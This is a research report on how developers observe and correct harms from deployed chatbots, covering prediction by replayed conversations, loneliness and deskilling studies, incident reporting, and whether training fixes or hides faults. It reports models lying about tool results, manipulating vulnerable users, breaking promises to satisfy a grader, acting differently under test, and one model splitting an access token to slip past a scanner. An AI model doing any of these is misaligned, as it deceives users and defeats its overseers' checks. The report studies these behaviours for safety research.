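| Users in distress | 800 million weekly users by late 2025 | OpenAI did not search conversations for distress | Staff foresaw the danger in 2020, and users, families and journalists later reported cases | Almost 3 years from launch to the first published estimates, with corrections continuing | How many crises ChatGPT caused or worsened |
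| Long-running model, 2026 | A limited group inside OpenAI | Existing tests missed the behaviour | People monitoring its internal use | OpenAI paused access and later restored it, but gave no dates | The rate of incidents, and faults that take longer to appear |

Companies choose which faults to write about, so the table probably makes their loops look better than they are. xAI and OpenAI explained the Grok and GPT-4o faults after millions of people could already see them. Companies have little incentive to publicise faults that only they have noticed, and they cannot report the ones they have missed.

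Companies' accounts can also end too early. OpenAI's explanation of the April update, read alone, gives the impression that the company solved the problem in five days. The Times reported in its investigation that the restored version was also sycophantic, and that staff had discussed the problem more explicitly than OpenAI's account suggested.

OpenAI's figures on users in distress also lack the independence of Michigan's infection counts. The company defined the problem, searched its own logs, changed the model and decided which results to publish. It openly warns that future figures may not be comparable with past ones because its methods will change. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the problem is growing or shrinking unless OpenAI also applies its old method to new conversations for a while.

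Company reports are still valuable, because no outsider could have produced the estimate of 560,000 people from public information. They are most credible when the company admits something embarrassing, as when OpenAI said it had overruled its testers' doubts. Claims that a correction worked deserve more caution, since the company benefits if people believe them.

Outsiders may also depend on employees to reveal what a company has left out. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote an open letter to its oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* argues that staff need to be able to disagree openly and work closely with independent experts. The three feared that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to do either. They are parties to the dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are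 circulating. But if they are right about the fear, OpenAI could lose the kind of warning that its testers gave before the April update, when every formal measure looked good.

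## Measurements of harm from AI systems in use

Before a release, a company can write down how often it expects each fault to occur and check the predictions afterwards. This makes a bad result harder to overlook or explain away. OpenAI has developed a method for making such predictions, but it measures only what a model writes. Slow and diffuse harms happen to the people who read the output, so researchers have also studied chatbot users and doctors over periods from a few weeks to more than a year.

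### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes a large random sample of recent conversations, removes details that identify the users, and picks one user message at random from each. It keeps the conversation up to and including that message, discards the rest, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. For example, if a user asked ChatGPT four questions about a rash and OpenAI picked the third, the unreleased model would answer that question.

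An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had been tracking. For each kind, whether already tracked or newly found, OpenAI sets the instructions that another model will use to grade the replies. OpenAI predicts that the misbehaviour will be as common after release as it is in these replies, so if 25 in 100,000 contain hateful content, it predicts the same rate after release. Once the model is in use, the company applies the same instructions to real conversations and compares the two rates.

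Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of fault, such as harassment, unsafe answers about self-harm, and lying about what a tool had found. The rates exclude business customers, temporary chats and users who had not let OpenAI learn from their data.

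Hospital teams often leave the prediction out of a PDSA cycle. Deployment simulation uses replay to predict a rate for every fault it tracks, without exposing users to the new model. But a PDSA prediction is also supposed to include a theory, and the replay doesn't explain the rates it predicts. Even when a predicted rate is right, OpenAI still hasn't learned why the model behaves as it does, or whether the next model will behave the same way.

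The method also reduces the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly all the examples from standard test sets.

### How good the predictions were

Nine categories of forbidden content had results from both deployment simulation and OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse difficult prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, a category's real rate changed at least 1.5-fold between one release and the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92%), and the usual tests did so in 7 (54%). Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremist content. These tests had found no extremist replies from any model, so they could not predict a change in either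 direction.

However, a company learns only after release which rates have changed that much. Across the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, deployment simulation did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The table shows some of its best and worst predictions, as rates per 100,000 replies.

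| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The replay predicted the rate of lying about tools very well. That rate tripled, so a forecast of no change would have missed the increase. The worst failure was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The replay predicted a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to technical differences between the replay and the real product. They estimate that without these differences, no prediction for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong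 by more than a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since removed what Williams and colleagues think was the main difference, but only predictions for later releases can show whether the repair worked.

The error on emotional reliance matters more for slow harm. This category covers replies that encourage a user to depend on the chatbot or put it before other people. The replay predicted a slight fall, but the real rate rose 2.5-fold, so anyone who trusted the prediction would have had no reason to look more closely. Technical differences may explain this error too. People may also have written differently to the new model, whereas the replay reuses messages they wrote to the older one.

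Williams and colleagues registered their first predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, but revised them in April after improving the method. They had not yet looked at the results, so they could not have fitted the predictions to them. But the revised predictions, which they use in their main analysis, came too late to influence the release. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures they compared these predictions with, and both corrections made their method look worse.

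OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate above 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. OpenAI assumed that its audit would catch any new fault that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. A fault at the 1 in 35,000 rate would occur about 20 times on average, which makes at least ten cases almost certain. The audit found nothing new. A fault just below that rate would still occur nearly 3,000 times in 100 million replies. The rule of three would give a stricter limit of about 1 in 233,000, but only if the audit never missed a case. OpenAI accepts that it cannot expect to measure faults rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and still relies on targeted tests for those.

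Outsiders can use a less accurate version of this method with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. A regulator or university could therefore roughly check a company's figures without seeing its logs.

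Deployment simulation can detect fairly common faults that a grader can recognise in the text, but not what happens to the reader. Even a perfect version would have trouble with effects that build up over months, because it scores one reply at a time. If a chatbot flatters someone slightly in each of 500 replies over a winter, a grader may find every reply acceptable. OpenAI tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement, but it was still trying to predict faults in the replies. Predicting loneliness would require a simulated user who becomes lonely the way real people do, and researchers would first have to find out how that happens.

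### Experiments on loneliness

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran one of the first large experiments on chatbot users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice).

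People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But the participants chose how long to talk. Someone going through a bad month may both talk more and feel lonelier, so this result does not show that the chatbot caused the loneliness.

Random assignment allowed the study to compare versions of the chatbot. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text, although this advantage faded with heavy use. The comparison is imperfect because the voices also led people to talk for longer. Since everyone had a chatbot, the study could not detect an effect that all versions shared. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues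 point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for work and practical tasks. They were randomly assigned to go without AI for two weeks or for one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and people in that group also reported seeing more people in person. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the roughly 70% of participants who answered.

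Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for things they would normally have asked a chatbot for, such as a recipe. By replacing these requests, a useful chatbot could plausibly make people lonelier even if all its replies were good. Replaying the same conversations would not reveal this effect.

The evidence is fairly weak. The researchers had planned the study to detect an effect three times as large, and small effects that only just reach significance often turn out to be overestimates. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. The two-week group could earn $80 for staying off AI and the other group less than $6, which may help explain why 14% of the first group and 26% of the second dropped out. An analysis that allowed for the uneven drop-out gave similar results. About a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used AI anyway,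 which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

If the effect is real, it is a good example of a diffuse harm. Suppose loneliness follows a normal curve and we call the loneliest 16% of users lonely. If average loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, that share would drop to 13.6%, which means over 2 million fewer lonely people among 100 million users. Hardly any of those people would have complained to OpenAI. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this size with a single comparison at the end of a trial, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or fewer if they measured each person several times.

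Experiments that gave people a chatbot have mostly found less harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a three-week trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, but a trial of that size would usually miss an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with its users and AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood at the time, but after a month it had made no discernible difference to their emotional or social health. That estimate was precise, but both groups used AI, so it doesn't show how using AI compares with not using it.

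These results do not contradict Zhao and colleagues. A few weeks with a chatbot may be too short to change anyone's habits, whereas their participants had already formed such habits. In their study, loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, as we would expect if the harm develops slowly. This is only weak evidence, because people who signed up early may differ in other ways.

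The longest of these studies of chatbot users, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who were heavily involved with the chatbots at the start tended to remain so. Those who were still heavily involved a year later spent less time with other people and had lower well-being.

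A year is long enough for a slow harm to appear, but this study can't establish the cause. It measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness may have come before the chatbot use. Nearly two thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did. The randomised studies can identify a cause but lasted a month or less. None of these studies combined random assignment with a year of follow-up, and detecting a slow and diffuse harm requires both.

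### Conversations that could weaken users' judgement

Logs are better suited to harms that are rare but visible in the text. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false or to let Claude make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. One model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and another rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In some of the severe cases, Claude assured people that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them.

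About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of false belief, and severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false belief. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% on software.

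Most of these figures measure risk rather than harm. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% that the user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and regretting it at once. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret a message may not come back and tell the chatbot. The model's ratings are also imprecise. More than 95% were within one level of human ratings, but on a four-level scale, a one-level difference can mean that the model rates a case as severe when a person would rate it as moderate.

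The study's most worrying result came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which someone seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that people had acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own. Training a model on such ratings could therefore make it worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

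Sharma and colleagues then tested a scoring model of the kind that developers use in training. They had Claude write many replies to 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement, and picked the highest-scoring ones. Selecting by score did not make replies of this kind much more or less common, so it neither reinforced users' apparent preference for them nor corrected for it.

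The share of rated interactions with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly from about June. Anthropic had released new models in May, but the rise was gradual. More vulnerable people may have started using Claude or rating its answers, or people may have become more willing to confide in it. Without a comparison group, researchers cannot use the logs to tell these explanations apart.

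For privacy reasons, the researchers looked at each conversation separately and did not follow users over time. If someone asked Claude to settle one small decision every evening until she no longer made any herself, each conversation could still look fine. The study's definition also excludes the loss of a skill unless it affects a person's judgement or ability to act on their values, so a trainee programmer who can no longer repair her own code would probably not count.

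### Endoscopists who had worked with AI

Skill loss is easier to study in tasks that have countable results and that people do both with and without a tool. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared how well 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it.

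*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a study in which endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted procedures in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI.

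In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied the question again in Norway, with 13 endoscopists and 5,013 procedures. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian figures count procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

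| Endoscopists | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not part of this comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group was significantly better or worse after it stopped using AI than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did their unassisted procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary.

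That is possible, but the Norwegian study could also have missed a loss. Its result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors had gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases and might have improved more without AI. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

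If the Polish result is right, a skill can fade within three months, much sooner than in the example of the trainee programmer. Hospitals could test this by adopting AI in random order and having doctors do some procedures without it throughout. But that would only cover doctors who had learned the job before using AI. The less experienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so we can't learn from either study how AI affects someone who trains with it from the first day.

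### Incident databases and pooled reports

Experiments and log searches cover only what researchers decide to measure. People who use a system, or live with someone who does, may notice other harms, so several organisations collect reports of AI incidents. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, searches the world's news for incidents.

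Most entries in the incident databases are news events, and they cover every kind of AI. One entry that Dai and colleagues cite is about New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. The complaint is about how the police used the software, not about a particular error it made. Researchers can count such events by type, but the counts depend on what journalists find interesting. The databases do not record how many people used each system, how many suffered the same harm without reporting it, or how often the harm would have happened without the system. Without these figures, twice as many incidents could mean a more dangerous product, a more popular one, or more attention from reporters.

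Social media has the same bias. Dai and colleagues think that OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update so quickly partly because its flattery affected nearly everyone and made for funny posts that other users could endorse and spread. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives with severe delusions that seemed to involve ChatGPT. Some of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the update could not fully explain them. National magazines reported individual cases, but no comparably quick correction followed. A fault that affects few people, or that nobody can show in a screenshot, may get even less attention.

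Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic approach, in which people report problems with one named system and an organisation combines the reports over time, with a plan for responding when a pattern appears. The organisation could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. They model it mainly on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the pooled reports suggested that the extra risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have found this sooner by comparing groups from the start.

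Dai and colleagues contrast this with an American database of complaints about banks. The agency that runs it passes each complaint to the bank, which must reply, but they know of no new enforcement or law that came from looking at the complaints together.

Comparing groups partly gets around the problem of missing reports. Suppose teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users but send 40% of the reports about a certain harm. Per user, they report it six times as often as other users. If we are confident that harmed teenagers are at most twice as likely to report as other harmed users, their risk must be at least three times as high. This works even if only one case in a hundred reaches the organisation, but it requires knowing what share of users are teenagers, which the company would have to supply. It also requires a believable limit on how much reporting differs between groups, and a campaign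 urging people to report the harm on a site popular with teenagers could easily push the difference past that limit.

Reports from relatives could be particularly useful for detecting delusions. In the Claude logs, most people who had adopted a false belief went on believing it, so they had no reason to complain. A partner can see and describe a change over weeks, which a search of single conversations would miss.

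Pooled reports work best for finding harms that someone notices and connects with the product, including rare ones that no researcher thought to measure, but they work poorly for diffuse harms. The participants who became less lonely without AI might never have suspected that it was making them lonelier, and a person who had lost a skill might notice only when the tool was unavailable.

According to Dai and colleagues, no public system of the kind they propose is yet in mainstream use for AI. A developer could run one most easily, because it knows when it changed the model and can withdraw the model, but it could also keep the findings to itself. An outside organisation could publish the findings, but it would depend on unreliable funding and could not change the product. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, pooled users' reports of YouTube videos they regretted watching and found that YouTube's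 recommendations were disproportionately responsible. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm in response to the findings.

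## Experiments on whether correction removes a fault or hides it

Even when a developer changes a system and says so, outsiders may not know whether the change worked. Complaints can stop because the fault is gone or because people no longer notice it.

Developers correct many faults through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a user who clicks a thumbs-up button, a paid rater, another model, or a program that runs tests. Training responds only to what the grader can detect, so Wentworth expects it to favour hidden problems.

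In an invented example, a chatbot's booking tool keeps failing. The chatbot can admit this (customers approve 20% of the time), falsely claim that it has booked the ticket (90%), or talk the customer out of travelling (60%). Training on approval therefore produces a chatbot that lies. If the developer then removes every lie from the training data, the remaining reply with the highest approval is to talk the customer out of the trip. The developer's count of lies falls to zero, but customers still don't learn that the tool is broken.

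### Training on simulated users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found much the same in an experiment with small models. They let a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 talk to users played by other language models. They collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, trained the model on these ratings, and repeated the process. This is a deploy-observe-adjust loop in which the developer observes only approval.

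Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. In a booking task, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and the users could not check whether this was true.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. That was unrealistic, so the researchers reran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions. It encouraged their bad habits and gave everyone else sensible advice.

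A company that tracked averages would probably miss this. Even if every reply to the vulnerable 2% became harmful, the overall share of harmful replies would rise by only two percentage points, while user satisfaction went up. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. The model's private reasoning was also unreliable evidence, because it almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user.

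The researchers then tried to correct the fault by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. In some runs, these examples made up three quarters of the data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the correction had worked.

The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model being trained stopped lying and began steering users away from booking at all. The filtering model was good at spotting open encouragement of drug use but often missed this subtler manipulation.

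The experiment shows that such a failure is possible but does not measure how common it is. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, which were up to three times as large. The GPT-4o update later showed that training partly on real users' ratings can also make a chatbot more sycophantic, though nobody has shown that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable users.

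### Repeated release as unstated training

A developer that ignores ratings may still train on users' preferences. People post the chatbot answers they like, and the next model learns from web text that includes those posts. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proved that this kind of selection amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody explicitly defined.

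Under REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning, an answer y to a prompt x changes the model in proportion to

R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, ∇ log π(y | x) is the change to the model's parameters that would make that answer more likely, and R is the reward. If R is 1 when someone shares the answer and 0 otherwise, unshared answers have no effect and each shared answer becomes more likely. Ordinary training on a collection of shared answers has the same effect. Answers from older models need an extra weight because the current model would produce them more or less often than those models did.

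To see how strong the effect could be, the researchers gave 1,000 puzzles of each of three kinds, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, to a small model, Qwen3 4B. A program kept the correct solutions, choosing the shortest when a puzzle had several, and the researchers trained the next generation of the model only on those. After five generations, the model solved about three times as many puzzles of two kinds and five times as many of the third.

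The program selected for exactly what the researchers wanted, but people share chatbot answers for many reasons, including that an answer flatters them or supports their side of an argument. Corrêa and colleagues warn that the unstated reward could work against safety training and that selection biases could build up over generations. One round's errors would become part of the next round's target, as they do when someone moves the funnel to wherever the last marble landed.

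They did not test this on any harm. The effect may also be weak compared with deliberate training, because developers filter web text and train their models further afterwards. But it would be hard to notice, because a company could correct flattery in one version and then train the next on flattering answers collected from the web, without anyone deciding to reward flattery.

### What a model believes its grader wants

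If a grader rewards honesty, an honest model and a model that only seeks a high score will behave the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (which tests AI models for deception), changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

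The researchers generated thousands of fake documents, including news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

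The models were snapshots from a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

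The second column shows that the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. In one run, it recalled that leadership would want it to admit failure, but reasoned that the grader would probably just check whether the code worked. It made the promise and then broke it. A developer who saw only the third column would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

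The researchers found a similar pattern in a task where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports. They also tested harmless habits, such as whether the model wrote code with single or double quotation marks, by setting the grader's supposed preference against those of users and OpenAI's leadership, and against an invented European law. Snapshots from later in the training run followed the grader's preference more often, while the results of conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The increase was clear on some sets of coding tasks and uncertain on others.

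To check the method, the researchers trained separate models, each to please a known party, and tested whether the method could identify that party. It mostly could, but on three of four sets of tasks, a model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because their training documents did make the model lean more towards users than the original model did.

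The growing gap between the percentages is more reliable than their exact values. Both sets of documents made the early snapshot break its promise less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. Also, nobody released these snapshots. Safety training might have reduced the grader's influence on the model's behavior. It might instead have taught the model that graders reward honesty, in which case the developer would have seen something like the 9%.

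Varied training may make this problem worse. A trick that exploits one test earns a reward only on that test, but working out what the grader rewards can earn one on any test. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a simple mathematical model, predicts that more varied training makes this reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it starts out very rare. Developers usually respond to a narrow correction by training on more kinds of cases, which could strengthen reward-seeking if the prediction is right.

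Researchers have only begun to measure such effects in real models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer could use such measurements to find out why a correction worked, which they can't learn from a lower rate of bad behaviour alone.

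### Training against covert behaviour

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested training meant to stop models from scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the people in charge would not accept. A fall in the measured rate of scheming is particularly hard to interpret, because covert actions would become rarer in tests whether the model had become more honest or better at recognising when it was being tested.

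The results give some support to the second explanation. Højmark and colleagues report that the training carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model had been more aware of its graders during training. They regard this as preliminary evidence that training may change what a model thinks people reward in one setting without changing its preferences.

Later work suggests that a model's behavior depends less on whether it recognizes a test than on what it infers the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models working as agents on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and to similar situations in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, whereas models that behaved well only when tested would have behaved better there.

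Telling a model that it was being tested did not significantly change its score. But telling it the test's true purpose shifted the score substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted it substantially in the other. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

This is reassuring about those six models, since the tests made them look less safe than they were in the situations Hsu and Arnesen compared. It is less reassuring about using tests to judge a correction, because a new round of training can raise a model's score by making it better at guessing what a test is for, without changing how it treats users. The comparison also depends on finding similar situations in real use and judging them correctly, which would be difficult for a fault that a model was concealing.

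### Evidence that corrections can work

In its July 2026 account of the long-running model, OpenAI reported that improving the model's performance on tests built from the incidents "led to safer behavior once deployed in production". This is the most direct evidence for the loop, because the company judged the correction by what happened in use. But it published no figures, and it had also added a monitor and given users more control, so some of the improvement may have come from those changes.

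It matters whether training prevented an unwanted action or the monitor stopped it, because the next model may find ways around the monitor, though the difference may not matter to people using the current model. The old model had already got past one safeguard by splitting an access token (a kind of digital password) into two pieces, so that a scanner looking for the whole token would not find it.

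In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and describing the incidents in detail, and thinks monitoring and reducing incidents are worthwhile. But thezvi worries that a model willing to get around its restrictions whenever it can is still misaligned, even if it now does so less often.

One of OpenAI's changes probably did address a cause. Training its models to remember instructions better kept them within those instructions for longer, which would help if a model had broken a rule because it forgot the rule. It would not help in the token case, where the model openly explained that it was trying to get past the scanner.

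There is also evidence that good behaviour can spread beyond the cases used in training. In 2026, OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations, and it did better on several other alignment tests. They did not release their training data, so *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) tried to reproduce the result with data its authors built themselves.

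Samyani and Jozdien succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. After about 51,000 practice answers, it did better on subjects they had left out of training and was more resistant to prompts meant to push it into a harmful role. Two other models improved much less. The researchers suspect that their data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

Better answers on unfamiliar subjects rule out simple memorisation of the training cases, but the model may still have learned what safety graders like in general. Resistance to harmful roles is stronger evidence because the prompt pushes the model towards bad behaviour, though such a prompt may also be easy to recognise as a test.

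### Ways to check a repair

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to expose faults. OpenAI acknowledges that each has limits. A developer can learn more from combining them if it chooses some measures that would detect a disguised fault.

The simplest experiment uses a held-out measure, one that the developer never uses in training or to choose between versions. Suppose a company tries 20 corrections, none of which works, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the held-out test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company releases whichever version passes, it needs a fresh test to find out whether the fault is gone or the version passed by luck.

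Checking vulnerable users separately can reveal a fault that is hard to see in an average over all users. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, and a correction cuts the share of harmful replies they get from 50% to 25%. Among all users, the rate of harmful replies falls only from 1% to 0.5%. By the sample size formula used earlier for anxiety, reviewers would need to read about 4,700 randomly chosen replies from each version to detect the change reliably, but only about 55 from each if they read only replies to vulnerable users. But they would first have to know which users were vulnerable, and the model might have learned to respond to a weakness that no reviewer had thought of.

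A developer could also change the model's beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. If a correction has really made a model honest, the model should stay honest when it believes the grader rewards something else. Telling the model this in a prompt is unreliable. When the researchers showed GPT-5.5 a conflict between what a grader and a user wanted, it treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user. Training the model on fake documents partly avoids this problem but takes a lot of work. For the coding habits alone, the researchers trained 36 copies of each snapshot.

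Researchers can also look inside the model. Anthropic used a detector that reads a model's internal activity and found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training score fell, which suggests that it had been using that representation to earn its score.

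Such tools can reveal a motive that appears in neither the model's answers nor its written reasoning. They are less useful for showing that a motive is absent, because a detector may miss some forms of it. If developers trained a model until the detector stopped reacting, they would again not know whether they had removed the motive or hidden it from the detector.

Outsiders can keep tests that a company has never seen. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let two organisations work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months on questions including whether training gives models a reason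 to undermine human control. Apollo may publish the conditions and limits of its work, which would let readers judge what its staff could have missed.

These checks are much easier for faults that show up in what a model writes or does. When a harm takes two years to appear, a developer has to judge its correction by some earlier sign, such as whether replies seem to encourage emotional reliance. If the developer also trains the model on that sign, the replies may look healthier while users become just as dependent as before, and nobody will know until the two years have passed.

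## Release rules that combine prior testing with later monitoring

Drug regulators also have to judge treatments by early signs, because the outcome patients care about may take years to appear. They limit how many people can receive a treatment before certain results are in, and they require the manufacturer to keep studying it afterwards.

### Trial phases and stopping rules

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials before approval. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen people to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Each phase is a deploy-observe-adjust loop, because researchers give some people the drug, study the results and change the dose or the choice of patients. But after each phase,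 the manufacturer has to show that the results justify going on.

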